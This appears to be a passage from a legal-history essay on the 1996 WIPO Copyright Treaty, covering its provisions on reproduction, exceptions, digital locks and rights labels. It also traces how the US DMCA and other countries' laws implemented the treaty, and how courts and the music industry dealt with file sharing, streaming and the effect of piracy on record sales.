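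Liedes knew that a right this wide could have unwanted effects. He saw two ways to prevent them, defining reproduction more narrowly or allowing exceptions, and he thought the Berne countries had already ruled out the first. His draft therefore let states exempt copies that were transient or incidental, or whose only purpose was to make a work perceptible, as long as the copying took place during a lawful use. Because the right would have been compulsory and the exemption optional, a telephone company that carried traffic through thirty countries would have needed each of them to pass the exemption.

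The conference replaced the article with an agreed statement attached to Article 1(4), which obliges members to comply with the main provisions of the Berne Convention. The statement's first sentence confirms that the reproduction right and its exceptions "fully apply in the digital environment". The second treats the "storage of a protected work in digital form in an electronic medium" as reproduction.

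The European Community had suggested a similar form in May, proposing to leave the text of the Berne Convention unchanged and record an interpretation beside it. Its version referred to "permanent or temporary storage" and gave uploading and downloading as examples, but the conference adopted neither the adjectives nor the examples. A film saved on a hard disk is clearly stored, but delegates had argued about whether a fragment held in memory for a fraction of a second is also "stored", and the statement does not settle that question. Supporters of the draft could argue that storage has no minimum length, and opponents could argue that the conference had deleted the article that would have covered such fragments.

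The Philippines' objection to the statement mattered because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules for interpreting treaties, gives special weight to agreements that all the parties make when they conclude a treaty. The other agreed statements also came late. The committee that negotiated the copyright treaty submitted WIPO's *Draft Agreed Statements Concerning Treaty No. 1* (1996) to the full conference on 20 December, the day the conference adopted the treaty.

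An agreed statement can be a good way to clarify an article when delegates agree on what the article means. The statement on physical facilities at least did that for the simplest cases. The statement on storage mostly allowed the conference to finish on time, and it left courts and legislators to interpret the statement as well as the article.

### Exceptions for uses nobody had thought of

A country may limit the rights in the treaty only if the limit passes the three-step test. Liedes explained the test with a photocopying example from a 1967 conference on the Berne Convention. Making a very large number of copies might conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, in which case no exception is allowed. Industrial firms that make a rather large number for their own use might not harm authors unreasonably if national law requires the firms to pay. A country could let individuals and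 scientists make a few copies without paying.

The Berne Convention already applied this test to copying. Draft Article 12 extended it to the treaty's new rights and to countries' exceptions to all the other Berne rights. These included the long-standing "minor reservations" for uses such as religious ceremonies and military bands. Liedes said he did not mean to abolish traditional exceptions, but he warned that some exceptions then in national law would fail the test and that even minor ones might undermine protection once works were digital. No government had submitted a proposal on exceptions for the February 1996 session, so the rights had been discussed much more than their limits.

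The conference kept the test almost word for word as Article 10, but it adopted an agreed statement that reads quite differently from Liedes's warning. Under the statement, members may carry their existing exceptions into the digital environment, "appropriately extend" them, and devise new ones suited to digital networks. Delegates also added two paragraphs to the preamble that had not been in the draft, one on balancing authors' rights against the public interest and one on copyright as an incentive to create.

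The permission to devise new exceptions is valuable because it lets a legislature allow a use nobody imagined in 1996 by passing a law, without asking other governments to amend the treaties. But countries must protect the rights and need not create exceptions, so a country that protects authors and makes no exception for libraries still complies. Any new exception must also pass the three-step test, whose terms are as open to argument as "adequate" and "effective" are.

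There is also a gap between Article 10, whose exceptions limit authors' rights, and Article 11, which requires states to protect locks. The law may allow a teacher to copy a short passage, but a lock can still prevent it because locks cannot distinguish lawful copying from piracy. Article 11 does not oblige states to protect a lock against acts that the law permits, but it does not require anyone to open the lock for the teacher either. How far an exception survives once a work is encrypted therefore depends on the implementing law.

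### Electronic labels, where the wording became tighter

The delegates did the reverse with electronic labels of what they had done with locks. WIPO's *Notes on Article 14* (1996) describe a short rule that would have required states to outlaw knowingly removing or altering such a label without authority, or distributing copies with the label removed. The rule would have applied even if the person had no copyright infringement in mind.

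Article 12 of the treaty adds the condition that the person must know that removing the label will "induce, enable, facilitate or conceal" an infringement. In civil cases, it is enough that the person had reasonable grounds to know. Suppose that a newspaper buys a photograph and shrinks it with software that the picture editor knows will strip out the photographer's name. The editor may well have broken the law under the draft, but not under the treaty unless there was reason to expect that the missing name would help somebody to infringe.

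The delegates also widened the article to cover information about terms of use. The draft had covered only labels that identify the work, its author or the owner of a right in it. An agreed statement bars governments from using the article to impose formalities that the Berne Convention forbids or to stop the free movement of goods. According to Liedes's notes, labels are voluntary and countries could avoid imposing technically impossible duties on broadcasters.

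The delegates could be more exact here, probably because the subject was simpler. Everyone knew what a label was and what a dishonest person might gain by removing it, but nobody knew which kinds of locks would succeed or what lawful reasons people would have for opening them. The comparison suggests that negotiators can be exact about conduct they understand and leave more open where they are guessing, even within the same treaty. Requiring a link to infringement also protects people who remove a label for reasons nobody had foreseen, and Article 11 has no equivalent for people who open locks.

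### Matters left out and duties that wait for harm

The conference left some disputes unresolved, the largest of which concerned imports. In many countries, an author's control over a particular copy ends once it has been sold, which is why second-hand bookshops are legal. Governments disagreed about whether a sale abroad should have the same effect. Liedes offered two alternative articles and admitted that they were apparently impossible to reconcile. He had a compromise in mind that would let importers bring in copies if the author had failed to supply the local market within, say, a year, but he had no time for the consultations it would have required. The adopted article leaves the matter to each country.

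Leaving a question out of a treaty is easy and does no harm where countries can live with different rules, but it is riskier when the rest of the treaty depends on the answer. Liability for other people's infringements was one such question, because an author whose rights under Article 8 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty were violated could still have nobody practical to sue.

The delegates had another reason to word articles loosely or leave issues out. Article 22 of the copyright treaty forbids reservations, which are formal declarations by which a state joins a treaty but opts out of some of its terms. A government that disliked a precise rule would have had to accept it or stay out of the treaty. Vague articles gave governments some of the freedom of reservations, but without a public record of which states had opted out of which terms.

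Article 7, a little-noticed provision, instead describes a harm in advance and imposes a duty only if that harm appears. A country must give authors of films control over commercial rental only if rental has led to "widespread copying" that seriously damages their right of reproduction. The rule came from the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property. Liedes would have extended this test to most kinds of work, but the conference kept it only for films.

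Such a conditional duty spares governments from regulating a problem that may never arise. It is also slow by design, because it begins only once the copying is widespread, and the article does not say how much copying is enough or who should measure it. Rental shops spread slowly enough for a legislature to notice. The delegates attached no such condition to the rules on online access and technological measures, which bind a country as soon as the treaty takes effect there, even if no one has begun to copy.

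## How the treaty text became national law

Article 11 left each legislature to decide what counted as adequate protection for digital locks, and the United States was the first large economy to do so. President Clinton signed the DMCA on 28 October 1998. It turned the treaty's single sentence on locks into section 1201 of the copyright title, which is more than three thousand words long. The United States ratified the WCT on 14 September 1999, the ninth country to do so after Indonesia, Moldova and six others, according to the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database.

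### The three bans in section 1201

Section 1201 distinguishes access locks from copy locks. An access lock, such as a password or encryption, keeps people from opening a work. A copy lock lets them open it but limits what they can do with it, for instance by allowing only a set number of copies.

The statute forbids breaking an access lock without the copyright owner's authority. Congress delayed this ban for two years, until October 2000. According to the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a lock qualifies if, in ordinary operation, it requires information or a process applied with the owner's authority before anyone can reach the work. The lock's strength is irrelevant, so Congress ruled out the argument that a lock is no longer "effective" once a hobbyist has opened it. The ban contains no wording about why someone breaks the lock.

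A separate rule forbids anyone to make, import or supply tools and services for breaking access locks. It covers a product that meets any one of three tests: its maker designed it primarily to break such locks, it has little other commercial use, or its seller markets it for breaking them. Congress thus restored much of the device ban that the Geneva conference had dropped, but left out the draft's condition about what the supplier knew.

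The third ban applies the same three tests to tools for breaking copy locks. Congress did not forbid the act of breaking a copy lock. Copyright law already covers anyone who breaks one to make illegal copies. Someone who breaks a copy lock for a lawful purpose, such as quotation, commits no offence but will struggle to find a lawful tool, since nobody may sell one.

In 2000, in a real case similar to the DVD example, a federal court in New York barred the publisher of a hacker magazine from posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts films on DVD, and from linking to copies elsewhere. The appeals court upheld the order in 2001, even though some people wanted to use the program to watch DVDs they had bought.

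The statute also specifies the "effective legal remedies" available in the United States. A court may award between $200 and $2,500 for each act or device. Anyone who breaks the rules wilfully and for commercial gain faces up to five years in prison for a first offence and up to ten for a later one.

### Exceptions and additions

Congress listed seven exceptions, most of them narrow. A non-profit library may break an access lock only to decide whether to acquire a copy, and only if it cannot reasonably get an identical copy in another form. Programmers may break locks to make their own software work with someone else's. Researchers may test encryption if they obtained the work lawfully, needed to break the lock for the research and tried in good faith to get permission. The other exceptions cover security testing authorised by the computer's owner, disabling undisclosed collection of personal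 data, police and intelligence work, and products that keep children away from online material.

Some of these exceptions allow people to break a lock but not to make or obtain a tool for doing so. The library exception expressly excludes such tools, and the privacy exception doesn't permit them. Programmers, encryption researchers and security testers may develop tools, within limits. There is no general exception for lawful use, although the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular kinds of work for three years at a time.

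The treaty did not require Congress to create any of these exceptions, but it allowed much wider ones. On a natural reading of Article 11, a country may let people bypass a digital lock for any lawful purpose.

Section 1201, which implemented Article 11, also contains a rule about video recorders that the article did not call for. The treaty's drafters had avoided naming equipment, but the 1998 law required new VHS recorders to respond to "automatic gain control", a specific system for spoiling copies of tapes. It exempted makers of Beta recorders until Americans bought a thousand of the machines in a single year.

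Congress followed the treaty more closely on electronic labels. Section 1202 keeps Article 12's link to infringement, but it goes beyond the treaty by forbidding false labels and covering non-electronic ones.

### The dispute over what the treaty required

Pamela Samuelson, who had warned in 1996 that a treaty would be hard to undo, argued in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 1999 that the anti-circumvention rules went well beyond what the treaty required. She wrote that the United States could have told other governments that its existing law was adequate, or passed a much narrower statute. Congress had considered a narrower bill, introduced in 1997 by Representatives Rick Boucher and Tom Campbell, that would have punished people who broke digital locks in order to infringe but would not have banned devices for breaking them. Samuelson also wanted a general exception for legitimate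 purposes, because legislators could not list every good reason for breaking a lock.

The existing law was secondary liability, under which someone who helps others infringe can be liable too. *Brave New World, Ten Years Later* (Hinze, 2007) reports that people discussed at the Geneva conference and afterwards whether this was enough to satisfy Article 11. The US patent office, headed by Bruce Lehman, did not accept that it was. Secondary liability would have caught fewer products than a ban on lock-breaking tools. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for selling video recorders, because people could use them for substantial lawful purposes, and many lock-breaking tools might have passed the same test.

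The fullest reply to critics such as Samuelson came from Mihály Ficsor, a Hungarian copyright lawyer who had led the preparations for the conference as WIPO's Assistant Director General. Ficsor (2010) argued that Article 11 requires countries to achieve a result, and that no country can provide "adequate" protection without cutting off the supply of tools for breaking locks. He reasoned that a law against the act alone would go largely unenforced, because people generally break locks at home, where the police can't watch them and privacy law restricts monitoring. Most of them, however, need a tool that somebody else has made. He also held that Article 11 covers access locks, because it protects locks used "in connection with" the exercise of authors' rights. He considered this phrase broader than the draft's wording and broad enough to include a lock that controls private viewing.

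Ficsor also relied on the negotiating history. Every proposal in treaty language before the conference covered the supply of devices, and he saw no sign that the delegates had abandoned the idea when they chose general words. But in Samuelson's 1997 account of the conference, which Geist quotes at length, some countries wanted no rule on circumvention, while others wanted to ban only devices with no purpose other than circumvention. The American delegation, short of support, had to find another country to introduce a compromise that American industry groups had worked out among themselves.

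If Samuelson's account is right, the general wording did not simply restate an agreement to ban devices. Samuelson and Ficsor both had a stake in the outcome. Samuelson had campaigned against the proposals. Ficsor was defending a treaty he had helped create, and according to Geist, he was by then working with the main American copyright lobby. Ficsor also relied heavily on the WIPO guide to the treaty, which he had written.

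Marybeth Peters, the head of the US Copyright Office, is a better witness because she supported the stricter law. She told a House subcommittee that "the treaties do not specifically require protection for access controls themselves", and she said much the same about the supply of devices. She wanted to go further because copyright owners would probably depend mainly on encryption online, and individuals who broke it were hard to find and sue. Ficsor quotes these passages and argues that, in context, they support his reading. But Peters was explaining what would make the law work, which doesn't show that the treaties required it.

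Jörg Reinbothe and Silke von Lewinski, who had worked on the negotiations for the European Community, also read the article more narrowly than Ficsor did. They later wrote a commentary on the treaties. In an exchange recorded by openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament quoted them as finding "no obligation to protect technological measures" where national law already permits the use.

Ficsor is right that a country would have trouble calling its protection adequate if it punished only the act of breaking locks and never caught anyone. This is a good reason for some control over tools, but it doesn't justify punishing people who open a lock for a purpose the law allows. The DMCA itself might also fail Ficsor's test, which is based on results. Hinze observed that a single skilled person can break a lock and put the unprotected file online for everyone, and that lock-breaking software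 stayed easy to find despite the American ban.

### Section 512 and the bargain over online services

Section 512 of the DMCA, the part that matters most to internet companies, does not implement the treaties. It is a safe harbour, a rule that shields parties from liability if they meet stated conditions. It covers four activities: carrying traffic, keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery, storing material for users, and linking to material through a directory or search engine.

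The conditions are strictest for storage and linking. Suppose a user puts a recording on a company's server without permission. The company is protected if it did not know of the infringement and did not profit directly from infringement it could control. If the record label sends a proper notice, the company must remove the file promptly. If the user objects, the company must restore the file ten to fourteen working days later unless the label has sued. The company doesn't have to decide who is right or search for infringements to keep the safe harbour. It must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate cases. A company that misses a condition loses the safe harbour, though a court may still find that it did nothing wrong.

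No treaty required these provisions. Claggett (2017), speaking as a US Copyright Office official, noted in *The Impact of International Copyright Treaties and Trade Agreements* that no multilateral agreement has similar ones. The closest text in the WCT is the agreed statement on physical facilities, which would not help a company that stores its users' files.

Section 512 came from the same dispute that had stalled the copyright bill in 1996. In 1997 the House held hearings on two separate bills, one to carry out the treaties and one to limit the liability of online companies. The telephone and online companies would not accept the treaty bill without some limit on their liability. They reached a settlement with the copyright industries in the spring of 1998. Congress combined the two subjects in one law, and the Senate approved its version 99 to 0 that May.

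This bargaining helps explain why the statute is so uneven. The telephone companies could block the bill, and they won detailed protection from liability. Electronics makers won a clause that exempted them from designing their products to respond to any particular digital lock, except under the rule for video recorders. Libraries and universities had less power to delay the bill, and they got exceptions that they could seldom use.

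Other governments handled online liability differently. A European directive of 2000 shields carriers, caches and hosts from liability for all illegal material, not only copyright infringements. However, it has no safe harbour for search engines and no detailed notice procedure. Canada's 2012 act requires internet providers to pass complaints on to the customer but does not require them to remove anything.

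### Making works available without a new right

Congress decided that American law needed no new wording to provide the making-available right. It concluded that authors' existing exclusive rights to copy, distribute, publicly perform and publicly display their works together covered everything in Article 8. According to Claggett, the United States had pressed in the negotiations for the flexibility to do this. Under this approach, which specialists call the "umbrella solution", a country must protect the activity but may choose how its law classifies it.

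Claggett conceded that the solution had caused confusion in the United States. The American distribution right covers distributing copies "to the public", and courts have disagreed about whether offering a song online counts if nobody can prove that anyone downloaded it. The treaty right fairly clearly covers the offer itself, and some American judges agreed that an offer was enough. But in 2008 a federal judge in Minnesota decided that he had been wrong to tell a jury this, and he ordered a new trial for Jammie Thomas, whom record companies had sued for sharing songs. He held that the treaties could not change his reading of the statute because American courts apply the implementing law, not the treaties themselves.

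The United States had done the most to promote the treaties, but it left its own courts unsure whether it had carried out one of the treaties' clearest rules, which gives copyright owners the exclusive right to offer their works online. The Copyright Office concluded in 2016 that existing American law does cover such offers, but a short clause in the DMCA would have prevented much of the argument in court.

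### Garage doors and computer games

American courts also disagreed over whether breaking an access lock is unlawful when nobody infringes copyright. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the lock protected a small program inside a garage door opener. Chamberlain's opener used a code that changed with each press of the button. Skylink sold a cheaper replacement remote that opened the door without following the code, and Chamberlain sued it for supplying a tool that broke an access lock.

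The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink because people who buy a garage door opener are entitled to use the program in it, and the remote did not help anyone infringe. The court held that a copyright owner must show a reasonable relationship between the access at issue and the rights that copyright protects. Otherwise any manufacturer could add a short program and a simple lock to its product and use copyright law to shut out competitors. The judges relied partly on a clause in section 1201 that preserves existing defences to infringement, including fair use.

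The Ninth Circuit refused to follow this reasoning in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about the online game *World of Warcraft*. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the game's early levels automatically. Blizzard, the game's publisher, used software called Warden to detect such programs and cut off the players using them. The court found that Glider users had broken Blizzard's terms but had not infringed its copyright. It still held MDY liable for supplying a tool that got around Warden. The court reasoned that Congress had given copyright owners a new right to control access, whether or not infringement followed.

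The Ninth Circuit bases its argument on a difference in wording. The rules on access locks refer to a "work protected under this title", while the rule on copy locks refers to "a right of a copyright owner". If Congress had wanted a link to infringement in both places, it could have used the same phrase twice. This reading is careful, but the Federal Circuit's fits better with the clause on defences and avoids results that few members of Congress probably wanted. Neither ruling binds the other court.

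*The Case for Flexibility in Implementing the WIPO Internet Treaties* (Geist, 2010) summarises a study by the Canadian law professor Ian Kerr, who found that Article 11 of the WIPO Copyright Treaty could be read in two ways. It could protect only digital locks that guard copyright, or it could create a separate right to control access. The US Congress wrote thousands of words on the subject without clearly choosing either reading.

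### What other countries enacted

The Bahamas joined both treaties on 11 July 2026 and became bound by them on 11 October. It was the 119th party to the WCT, by a count of entries in the Dutch government's treaty database. WIPO (2025) listed 114 parties to the WPPT in March 2025, and the database's *WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (WPPT) (1996)* shows only the Bahamas joining since then, which makes 115. Seven countries that signed the WCT have never ratified it, including South Africa, whose delegate had urged international action in Geneva, and Kenya, whose delegate had presided over the conference.

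Countries with very different laws on digital locks have joined the treaties. The following table describes each law as first enacted or proposed.

| Law | Timing | What it forbids | Lawful uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: DMCA, 1998 | Signed April 1997; law 18 months later; bound March 2002 | Breaking access locks; supplying tools for access or copy locks | Listed exceptions and temporary exemptions |
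| European Union: directive of 2001, Article 6 | Signed December 1996; directive 4 years 5 months later; bound March 2010 | Knowingly breaking either kind of lock; supplying tools | States must secure seven kinds of exception if owners do not, but not for on-demand services under contract |
| Canada: Bill C-60, 2005 (failed) | Signed December 1997; bill 7½ years later | Breaking a lock in order to infringe; no general ban on tools | Outside the ban |
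| Canada: Bill C-61, 2008 (failed) | Bill 10½ years after signature | Much the same as the 2012 act | Listed exceptions |
| Canada: Copyright Modernization Act, 2012 | Law 14½ years after signature; bound August 2014 | Breaking access locks; supplying tools for access or copy locks | Listed exceptions; no fixed-sum damages against individuals for private purposes |
| India: amendment of 2012 | Never signed; law 15½ years after the treaty's adoption; bound December 2018 | Breaking a lock with intent to infringe; no separate ban on tools | Any purpose the copyright act does not expressly prohibit |
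| Japan: amendment of 1999 | Never signed; law 2½ years after adoption; bound March 2002 | Supplying tools that defeat copy locks | Breaking a lock was not itself an offence, but knowingly copying past one lost the private-copying exception |
| New Zealand: amendment of 2008 | Never signed; law 11 years after adoption; bound March 2019 | Supplying tools or services that the supplier knows or should know will serve infringement | Breaking a lock remains legal; libraries and schools may do it for users |

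The European directive bans more conduct than the DMCA, since it covers the act of breaking a copy lock, but it also has a rule meant to keep exceptions usable. For example, if a publisher's lock prevents a blind reader from making an accessible copy, the publisher is supposed to provide a way to make one, and the state must step in if it does not. That rule's largest gap is for works that people obtain on demand under a contract, which later became a normal way to get films and music. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive protects only locks that guard against acts needing the copyright owner's permission, which is closer to *Chamberlain* than to *MDY*.

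India and New Zealand made nearly opposite choices. India punishes breaking a digital lock to infringe copyright with up to two years in prison, but does not separately ban the tools for doing it. Anyone who helps another person break a lock for a lawful purpose must keep a record of who asked and why. New Zealand restricts the tools but does not ban the act of breaking a lock. Both countries have joined the treaty, but neither law meets its requirements as Ficsor describes them.

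When the EU and sixteen of its member states ratified the treaties in December 2009, *Invitation to Canada to join the international community* (Ficsor, 2009) cited the growing membership as confirmation that the treaties could govern digital copyright. The number of members shows that governments found the text acceptable, but not that they agreed on its meaning. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice helps to interpret a treaty only if it establishes agreement among the parties. There is little sign of such agreement on circumvention tools or on digital locks that block lawful uses.

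### Open wording and domestic politics

These differences may have arisen because Article 11 was too vague to produce similar laws. If so, laws should differ less where the treaty is more exact. The rules on electronic labels provide a rough test, because Article 12 specifies what a person must do and know to be liable. The American, European and Canadian rules on labels all keep that article's link to infringement, although the same three legislatures treated lawful reasons for opening locks quite differently. But few people had any reason to defend the removal of labels, so legislators might have agreed about them even under a vague article.

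Domestic politics is the other explanation. Canada provides the best evidence for it, because its bills changed while the wording of Article 11 stayed the same. Law Journal Newsletters' *Slouching Toward WIPO* (2006) traces Bill C-60 to a long consultation under Liberal governments. That bill would have allowed people to break digital locks for lawful purposes. Three years after C-60, a Conservative government proposed a much stricter law, and its next bill, C-32 in 2010, kept largely the same rules on locks. Elections intervened before any of the three bills passed. The Conservatives won a majority in 2011 and then passed the strict version.

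Canada drafted its copyright bill, C-32, after years of American pressure to carry out the treaties. According to Geist, some people in the Canadian government treated American approval as a test the bill had to pass, and its rules on digital locks were even more restrictive than those in the DMCA. When a treaty is vague, a powerful government can promote its own statute as the correct reading, and a weaker one may find it easier to copy that statute than to argue. Samuelson had expected something like this in 1997, when she wrote that the words "adequate" and "effective" would allow American firms to challenge foreign laws they considered deficient.

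The two explanations are compatible, because the treaty's open wording allowed a wide range of laws, and domestic and international politics determined which of them each country adopted. The American record supports this, since the Boucher–Campbell bill and the DMCA were both attempts to implement the same treaty sentence. Section 512 shows that politics could also produce rules on matters where the treaty gave no guidance.

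These few laws are not independent evidence, however, because the European directive's tests for illegal tools closely resemble the American ones, and countries that legislated later could study a decade of experience with the DMCA. Comparing the laws also doesn't show what would have happened under a more exact treaty. It might have produced more uniform laws, or fewer countries might have joined.

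The timing also makes it harder to claim that the treaty caused these laws. New Zealand legislated ten years before it joined the treaty, and India six years before, so neither had a duty to protect locks at the time. They probably borrowed the idea from the treaty or from countries that had already acted on it. A treaty can spread a rule well beyond its members, but a country that isn't bound by the treaty can leave out whatever it dislikes, as India did with the ban on tools.

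## What happened when mass file sharing arrived

A Napster user installed free software, put MP3 files in a "user library" folder and logged on. The software sent the names of the files, but not the songs, to Napster's servers, which indexed everything that connected users were offering. When a listener chose a song, the server supplied the internet address of a computer that had it, and the listener's computer copied the song directly from that one. The Ninth Circuit described this design in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the appeal ruling that ended Napster's free service.

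The technological measures that the treaties protect did little to stop file sharing, because most of the songs came from compact discs. CDs are not encrypted, so "ripping" software can copy their tracks to a hard disk as MP3 files without breaking a lock. The ban on breaking locks therefore did not apply to the copying that Napster depended on. Encrypting new discs would have helped little, since existing CD players could not decrypt them and listeners already owned many older discs.

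As Hinze observed, one unlocked copy can supply everyone. If everyone with a copy passed it to one new person a day, a single copy would become more than a million in twenty days.

### The law that stopped Napster and Grokster

Record companies sued Napster in December 1999. The judges found that users who downloaded songs violated the reproduction right and that users who listed songs for others violated the distribution right. Both rights were in the American statute long before the WIPO treaties of 1996. Napster replied that people were sampling music before buying it, or downloading songs they already owned on CD. The judges rejected both defences because samplers kept full, permanent copies, and users who listed a song so they could reach it from elsewhere also made it available to millions of other people.

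The judges held that Napster itself was probably liable under two older forms of secondary liability. Contributory infringement covers someone who knows of an infringement and materially helps it. The recording industry had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files, and some of them remained available. Vicarious infringement covers someone who profits from an infringement and has the power to stop it. Napster's future income depended on attracting users with free music, and it could close their accounts. But following the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's video recorders, the judges said that an operator with no specific information about infringement is not liable merely because its network's design allows it.

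The next generation of programs had no central index. On the network that Grokster's software used, searches went to other users' computers, some of which held temporary indexes. Some versions of StreamCast's rival program, Morpheus, did not use temporary indexes either. Neither company could see who was copying what, and the Ninth Circuit ruled in their favour because they had no specific knowledge of infringement that they could act on.

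In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling. It held that a company is liable for its users' infringements if it distributes a product to promote infringement and shows that aim by its words or actions. Both companies had courted former Napster users, neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both earned more from advertising when people used their software more. The Congressional Research Service described this "inducement" rule as a new theory in copyright, but the Court drew it from the common law and patent cases and did not rely on the treaties or the DMCA.

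The DMCA played only a small part in these cases. Napster claimed the Act's safe harbour for service providers, but the Ninth Circuit left that question for trial, and Napster went bankrupt before a trial took place. In 2003 another appeals court rejected the same claim from Aimster, a similar service, because Aimster had done nothing to discourage repeat infringers.

In 2017, eighteen years after Napster's launch, the EU's Court of Justice held that the operators of The Pirate Bay, an index for a later kind of file-sharing network, were themselves communicating works to the public. The court was applying the European directive that implements Article 8 of the WCT, so the ruling confirmed that the article's neutral wording could cover a file-sharing index.

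### Suits against listeners

American record companies began suing individual users in September 2003 and had sued about 35,000 people by the end of 2008. The companies relied on the same reproduction and distribution rights as in the Napster case, and on the fixed-sum damages that American copyright law had long allowed. One defendant, Jammie Thomas, won a new trial, but the second jury ordered her to pay $1.92 million for 24 songs. An appeals court set the final amount at $222,000 in 2012.

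The DMCA initially helped record companies find people to sue. One of its clauses lets a copyright owner obtain a subpoena for a suspected infringer's name without first filing a lawsuit. In December 2003, an appeals court ruled in a case against the telephone company Verizon that this clause does not apply to an internet provider that only carries the traffic. The record companies then had to sue unnamed users and ask a judge to order the provider to identify them.

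Bruce Lehman later blamed the service providers for this outcome. *McGill Conference Offers Perspectives on New Media and Copyright Reform* (2007), a diplomatic cable from the U.S. Consulate Montreal, reports that he told a conference at McGill University in March 2007 that individuals were held responsible because big companies had lobbied to exempt themselves. He was partly right, since the safe harbour discouraged lawsuits against providers that met its conditions. But the record companies had first sued the firms behind the software, and they turned to suing listeners after a trial court ruled for Grokster in April 2003.

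The lawsuits didn't end file sharing. *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales* (Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf, 2007) cites figures of about 3.5 million simultaneous users on the largest network in December 2002, after Napster had closed, and about 10 million across the major networks in 2006. In December 2008, the industry announced that it would stop suing users in large numbers.

### How much of the fall in sales file sharing caused

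Record companies worldwide took in $22.3 billion in 1999, almost all of it from CDs and other physical formats. According to the *Global Music Report* (2026) from IFPI, the industry's international federation, revenue fell to $18.7 billion in 2005, $14.6 billion in 2009 and a low of $13.1 billion in 2014. It then rose every year, passing the 1999 figure in 2021 and reaching $31.7 billion in 2025. Physical sales were $5.3 billion in both 2014 and 2025, so they account for none of the recovery. Streaming grew from $1.8 billion to $22 billion over the same period.

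These figures are not adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices have nearly doubled since 1999, so that year's revenue would be worth about $43 billion in 2025 dollars, and the industry's revenue is still roughly a quarter below that. The comparison is approximate because IFPI restates past revenue at current exchange rates every year. Fortune (2017) reported that American revenue in 2016 was still only half that of 1999, even though streaming had just passed half of the total. RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Revenue Report* (2026) puts American revenue in 2025 at $11.5 billion, but it uses wholesale prices, so this figure is not directly comparable with the older retail ones.

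Music sales began to fall soon after Napster appeared, but the timing alone cannot show how much of the fall Napster and its successors caused. Comparing sales and downloads across albums cannot show this either, because popular albums have more of both, even if downloading reduces sales.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf tried to get around this by using German school holidays. They obtained the logs of two file-sharing servers for the last 17 weeks of 2002, which recorded 1.75 million downloads, and matched the songs Americans downloaded to weekly American sales of 680 albums. When German schoolchildren were on holiday, more of them shared files online, so Americans could download more quickly. The holidays should not have affected American record sales in any other way, so any resulting change in sales would show the effect of downloading.

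Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf found that file sharing had an effect on album sales that they could not distinguish from zero. Even their least precise estimates ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums a year, about 3% of sales and less than a third of the fall in 2002. They also reported that households without a computer had cut their spending on CDs by 43% since 1999. This suggests that something other than file sharing contributed to the decline, but households still without a computer in 2004 probably differed from those without one in 1999, and some of them could get copied discs from friends.

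Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, criticized the use of German school holidays as a measure of supply. In *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, he calculated that, on Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's figures, American file sharing would fall to zero if every German secondary student went to school. This is a serious objection because their main result depends on that measure being sensible. In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible*, he added that they had never made the download data public, so other researchers could not check it.

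Surveys of listeners suggest that downloading reduced music sales somewhat. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel surveyed American college students and found no relationship between downloading and buying for the biggest hits. Across all the music the students acquired in 2003, however, every five albums downloaded displaced about one purchase. Alejandro Zentner also found some lost sales, using a European survey. He compared people with different internet connections and skills because he reasoned that these affect downloading more than they affect taste in music. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf object that neither survey covers a representative sample of file sharers, so neither can be used to calculate the industry's total losses.

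Economists disagree even about how to summarise this research. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2009), in *File-Sharing and Copyright*, wrote that many studies attribute up to a fifth of the decline in sales to file sharing, while Liebowitz holds that most studies imply it caused the entire decline until about 2005. The size of the loss depends heavily on how many files people downloaded, and nobody had a reliable count. One lost sale for every five downloads is a small loss if people download little, but an enormous one if downloads far outnumber purchases. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, still held that piracy was not the main cause, but described it as a contributor. The evidence as a whole supports a real loss but not a precise estimate of how much of the decline file sharing caused. The effects were probably also uneven. Lee,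 an economist at Queen's University in Canada, later studied private file-sharing networks and found that digital sales were more vulnerable than physical ones, and that lesser-known artists gained more from word of mouth.

### The end of locked downloads and the rise of streaming

Record companies locked the songs they sold as downloads. Apple's iTunes Store, which opened in April 2003, sold encrypted files that played only in Apple's software and on its iPod. Buyers could legally burn the songs to an ordinary CD and rip that disc into unlocked files, so the lock inconvenienced paying customers and did little to stop anyone else from copying the songs. People who downloaded the same song from a file-sharing network got an unrestricted file.

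In February 2007, Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, pointed out the inconsistency of locking songs sold online but not those sold on CD. Online stores had sold fewer than 2 billion songs in 2006, he wrote, while record companies had sold more than 20 billion on CD. The record company EMI began selling unlocked songs through Apple that spring, and by January 2009 all the large record companies had agreed to do so. They also had a commercial motive, because Apple's locks tied customers to Apple's players, which strengthened Apple's position in price negotiations. Music sellers stopped using the locks without any legislature having to act, though the laws against breaking locks stayed in force.

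Digital locks returned with streaming, where they serve a different purpose. A subscriber pays for access to a catalogue and owns none of it, so services use encryption to cut off people who stop paying, including those who have saved songs to play offline. At the McGill conference, Ann Chaitovitz, a lawyer at the US patent office, defended the DMCA on these grounds. She said that music subscriptions and online film services relied on access controls, and that copyright owners would be more willing to offer such services if they were confident of protection.

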